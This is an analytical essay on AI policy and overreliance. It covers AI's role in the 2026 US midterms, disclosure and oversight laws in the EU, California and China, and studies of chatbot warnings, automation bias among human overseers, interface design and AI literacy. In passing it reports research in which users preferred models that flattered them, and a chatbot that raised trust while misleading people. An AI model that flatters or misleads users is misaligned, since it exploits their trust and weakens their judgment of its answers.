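The November 2026 elections tested whether public opinion about AI affects policy. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and the time children spend with chatbots. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale, in its briefing for companies, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls AI a newly prominent issue and expects it to top the new Congress's agenda.

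Analysts disagree about how much AI affected the 2026 midterms. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) writes that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) describe a similar view as uncontroversial. But in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, Chow (2026) credits anger over data centers with helping Democrats win. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) cites an NBC exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote.

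These findings can all be true, because a lifelong Democrat may care a great deal about a data center and still vote as before. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, so it can't show how many voters cared about AI itself.

The effect on local policy is much clearer. Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on data centers, 40 of which went against the industry. Money was a large part of the dispute. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes an earlier Politico poll in which 37% supported a new data center in their area. Support fell to 23% if it would add $5 to their monthly energy bill, and to 12% if it would add $50. The main concern was electricity costs for 29% of respondents, blackouts for 24% and job losses for 21%.

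A voter can object to a higher electricity bill without having any opinion about what AI can do. Someone who thinks chatbots are useless may object even more, since they would be paying for something worthless. Fear for jobs depends on capability, but it is reasonable, because AI systems now do much of the programming at the companies that build them. Fluency matters most directly in the case of children's use of chatbots. Parents may worry because chatbots converse so well, and they can be right to worry without misjudging anything.

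Fluency therefore explains little of what voters demanded. It could still have had a hidden effect. For example, people might have wanted even stricter rules if they had noticed more of the errors in chatbots' answers. Costello and colleagues found that a single conversation raised trust in AI, even when the chatbot was misleading people, and Bullock and colleagues found that people who trust AI more support fewer restrictions. Nobody seems to have tested whether the trust gained from a conversation reduces support for restrictions.

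Any effect of fluency would probably be weak by the time it reached policy. Suppose that fluency correlates at 0.3 with beliefs about AI, those beliefs at 0.3 with support for oversight, and that support at 0.3 with how people vote. If these correlations multiply, fluency and votes would correlate at only 0.027.

Politicians can also shape public opinion and pass laws that voters didn't ask for. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) quotes a Semafor report that Democrats in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centers, which may have shaped opinion as well as followed it. Hashim expects the new Congress to pass a bill requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. If the president signs it, people who voted over their electricity bills could end up with a law about model testing. Most lawmakers are also laypeople in AI, so a fluent chatbot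 could influence policy by impressing or disappointing a few hundred of them, without changing public opinion.

### Laws that address these biases

Some laws already address the ways people misjudge AI, whatever the public thinks about fluency. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of their possible tendency to rely on them too much, known as automation bias. This requirement was originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, until December 2027 for many of these systems. The article covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but it wouldn't normally cover a tenant who asks a general chatbot about a deposit.

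From August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of ordinary chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI, unless that is obvious from the context.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could think it was human. At least every three hours, operators must also remind users they know to be minors that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. In December 2025 China's internet regulator published draft measures that would require humanlike AI services to tell users they are talking to an AI and remind them to pause after two hours of continuous use.

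The duty to disclose corrects only the mistake of taking a program for a person. That is useful, because people may want to know who or what is reading their secrets. But Weizenbaum's secretary knew that ELIZA was a program, and the participants in Steyvers and colleagues' experiments knew that an LLM had written the answers they overrated. Disclosure could even make some answers more persuasive, since Colombatto and Fleming found that people attribute more confidence to an AI than to an anonymous person. A reminder every three hours may help a teenager put the phone down, but it doesn't indicate which answers were wrong.

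### Whether warnings help

A warning that a chatbot makes mistakes is closer to what the tenant needs. The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist had tested such a warning earlier, in October 2023, on 508 people. Everyone read a conversation in which a chatbot gave advice about nanoparticles in sunscreen, and half also saw a disclaimer that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and its information could be poor. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its advice. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter.

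Inattention doesn't seem to explain the result. Although 55% of participants failed a check of whether they remembered the information about data sources, excluding them made no difference. A more serious limitation is that all of the chatbot's advice was accurate. An ideal warning would reduce belief only in false advice, so this experiment couldn't have detected its most important benefit.

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) showed 419 Americans 18 questions with answers from GPT-3.5. Six answers were true, six contained subtle fabrications and six contained obvious ones. Participants rated each answer's accuracy from 1 to 5. About half of them were also warned, beside every answer, that it might contain inaccurate information.

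| Answer | Without the warning | With the warning |
|---|---|---|
| True | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Subtly false | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Glaringly false | 2.56 | 2.30 |

The warning slightly lowered belief in false answers and left belief in true ones almost unchanged, so people became a little better at telling them apart. But even with the warning, they rated subtly false answers above the midpoint of the scale and were no less likely to share false answers.

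The false answers also contained clues. One subtle invention gave the sun a "pale violet hue" when seen from space, and the glaring version said that space agencies keep the sun's colour secret. A warning can prompt a reader to notice that something sounds odd, but it would probably help the tenant less because a thirty-day deadline sounds plausible. In the medical advice study that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, a similar notice had no effect on medical students.

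Participants in this experiment had to rate accuracy 18 times, with a warning in view each time, and two thirds of the answers were false. Chatbot users rarely stop to rate anything, and most of what they read is true, so they have little reason to keep paying attention to a warning. A warning would be more informative if it appeared mainly on doubtful answers, and the same is true of a chatbot's "I'm not sure".

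### Human overseers with the same bias

Requiring a person to approve an AI's decisions is a stronger measure than a warning. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, reviewed 41 policies of this kind in 2022. He argued that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require, partly because they defer to the algorithm they are supposed to correct. He also argued that the policies make it easier for agencies to adopt faulty algorithms, because a human seems to be in charge. *Capability Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human LLM Collaboration* (2026) cites this work for the point that oversight often becomes "procedural rather than substantive".

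A made-up example shows how little a human check can achieve. An algorithm decides 1,000 benefit claims and gets 50 wrong. The overseer catches 40% of the errors but also overturns 2% of the correct decisions. That corrects 20 decisions and spoils 19, leaving 49 wrong. The agency can say that a human approved every decision, but the 1,000 reviews it paid for reduced the number of errors by only one.

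The overseer in this example is reasonably careful and lets 98% of the correct decisions stand. But correct decisions are so much more common than errors that even a low rate of false alarms cancels most of the benefit. As an algorithm improves, its overseer needs to become more selective about overriding it, which is hard for someone who rarely sees an error.

Mandatory checkpoints don't guarantee that people check an AI system's work. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) tested an AI system for reviewing scientific literature with such checkpoints. After a short session, 22 of 63 participants still reported high trust in its summaries without further checking. This figure comes from participants' ratings, not a record of what they did, but it suggests that people can click through a checkpoint without checking the output. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes research in which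 even experienced developers treated an AI agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests.

Green's argument doesn't show that human oversight is always useless. In one of the trials on automation bias, physicians did better when a traffic-light signal indicated which recommendations to doubt. A human reviewer can also hear an appeal from someone who knows that a decision is wrong, so the reviewer doesn't have to spot the error alone. Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that people can oversee an algorithm before they use it, and to submit that evidence to public review. Agencies could collect some of it by slipping known errors into the queue and counting how many the overseers catch. Article 14 would be much more demanding if regulators took "effectively" to mean passing a test like that than if they accepted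 a training slide about automation bias.

### Interfaces that are not chatbots

Another approach is to change what people see. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites work that criticizes the chatbot format for removing the friction people need to judge for themselves. A chatbot gives one authoritative answer in an agreeable tone, hides how it reached that answer, and keeps the interaction smooth.

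A tool for tenants could instead ask where the tenant lives and when the tenancy ended, then show the relevant section of the statute with the deadline highlighted and the exceptions beside it as checkboxes. An LLM might still find and sort the material, but the tenant would read the law first and could check the answer in seconds.

Some evidence supports this idea. In experiments by Anderl and colleagues and by Zalass-Knyziak and Cantarero, people told true from false somewhat better on a static page than in a chat. But those experiments changed only the appearance of the text. The tool for tenants would also show users the evidence, which is probably the more important change. A chatbot could do this too, by showing the same section of the statute above its answer.

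Abandoning chat wouldn't remove automation bias, since cockpit aids and mammogram categories shown on their own also produce it. Chat also helps people who don't know the legal term for their problem, because they can describe it in their own words and ask what the answer means. A form can only help with the questions its designer expected, so a tenant with an unusual problem might give up on it and never learn that the law was on their side.

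The commercial obstacle may be the hardest to overcome because, as Buçinca and colleagues found, people dislike the designs that most reduce overreliance. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also describes research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. A company that designs against overreliance risks losing customers to one that doesn't. That is an argument for a legal requirement on every company, at least where a wrong answer could do serious harm.

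### Whether AI literacy protects people

Many people would rather teach users than regulate interfaces. *I know very well, but all the same…*, a November 2026 essay from 4TU.Ethics, argues that this focus is wrong. It accepts that people need to know a chatbot is a mechanism, but holds that knowing this doesn't protect them, because the problem often lies in what they want. It names the "Critical AI Literacies" of Olivia Guest and colleagues as the strongest version of the opposing view.

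The essay's argument is plausible for its subject, harmful attachment to chatbots. A lonely person can know exactly how a companion chatbot works and still want to talk to it every night. The essay's opening example, Weizenbaum's secretary, is weaker because she may have wanted privacy without being under any illusion.

The argument applies less well to mistakes about capability. The tenant may want the matter settled and so be inclined to accept an easy answer, but also wants the deadline to be correct. Learning that this chatbot gets one in five such questions wrong would therefore give the tenant a reason to check.

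Experiments give reason to doubt that general lessons about AI help people judge its answers. Physicians who had taken a 20-hour AI course still did worse when ChatGPT gave them flawed recommendations, and Chen and colleagues' video on next-word prediction hardly changed how often people accepted an LLM's answers. But neither study compared people who knew a particular system's error rate on the task with people who didn't. Lessons about how LLMs work also seem poorly suited to teaching someone to check a deadline. People may not need to understand how a system works if they know how often it makes mistakes, just as a driver can stay safe without understanding the engine if they know the car's stopping distance.

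More specific teaching, such as the descriptions of a system's weak points that Blanchard and colleagues reviewed, looks more promising. Such lessons go out of date quickly. A user who learned in 2023 that chatbots can't do mathematics would now be badly wrong. Someone would have to keep measuring how well current systems do on common questions and publish the results where users will see them. The same results would help voters, who have to decide how much oversight AI needs without knowing how often it is right.
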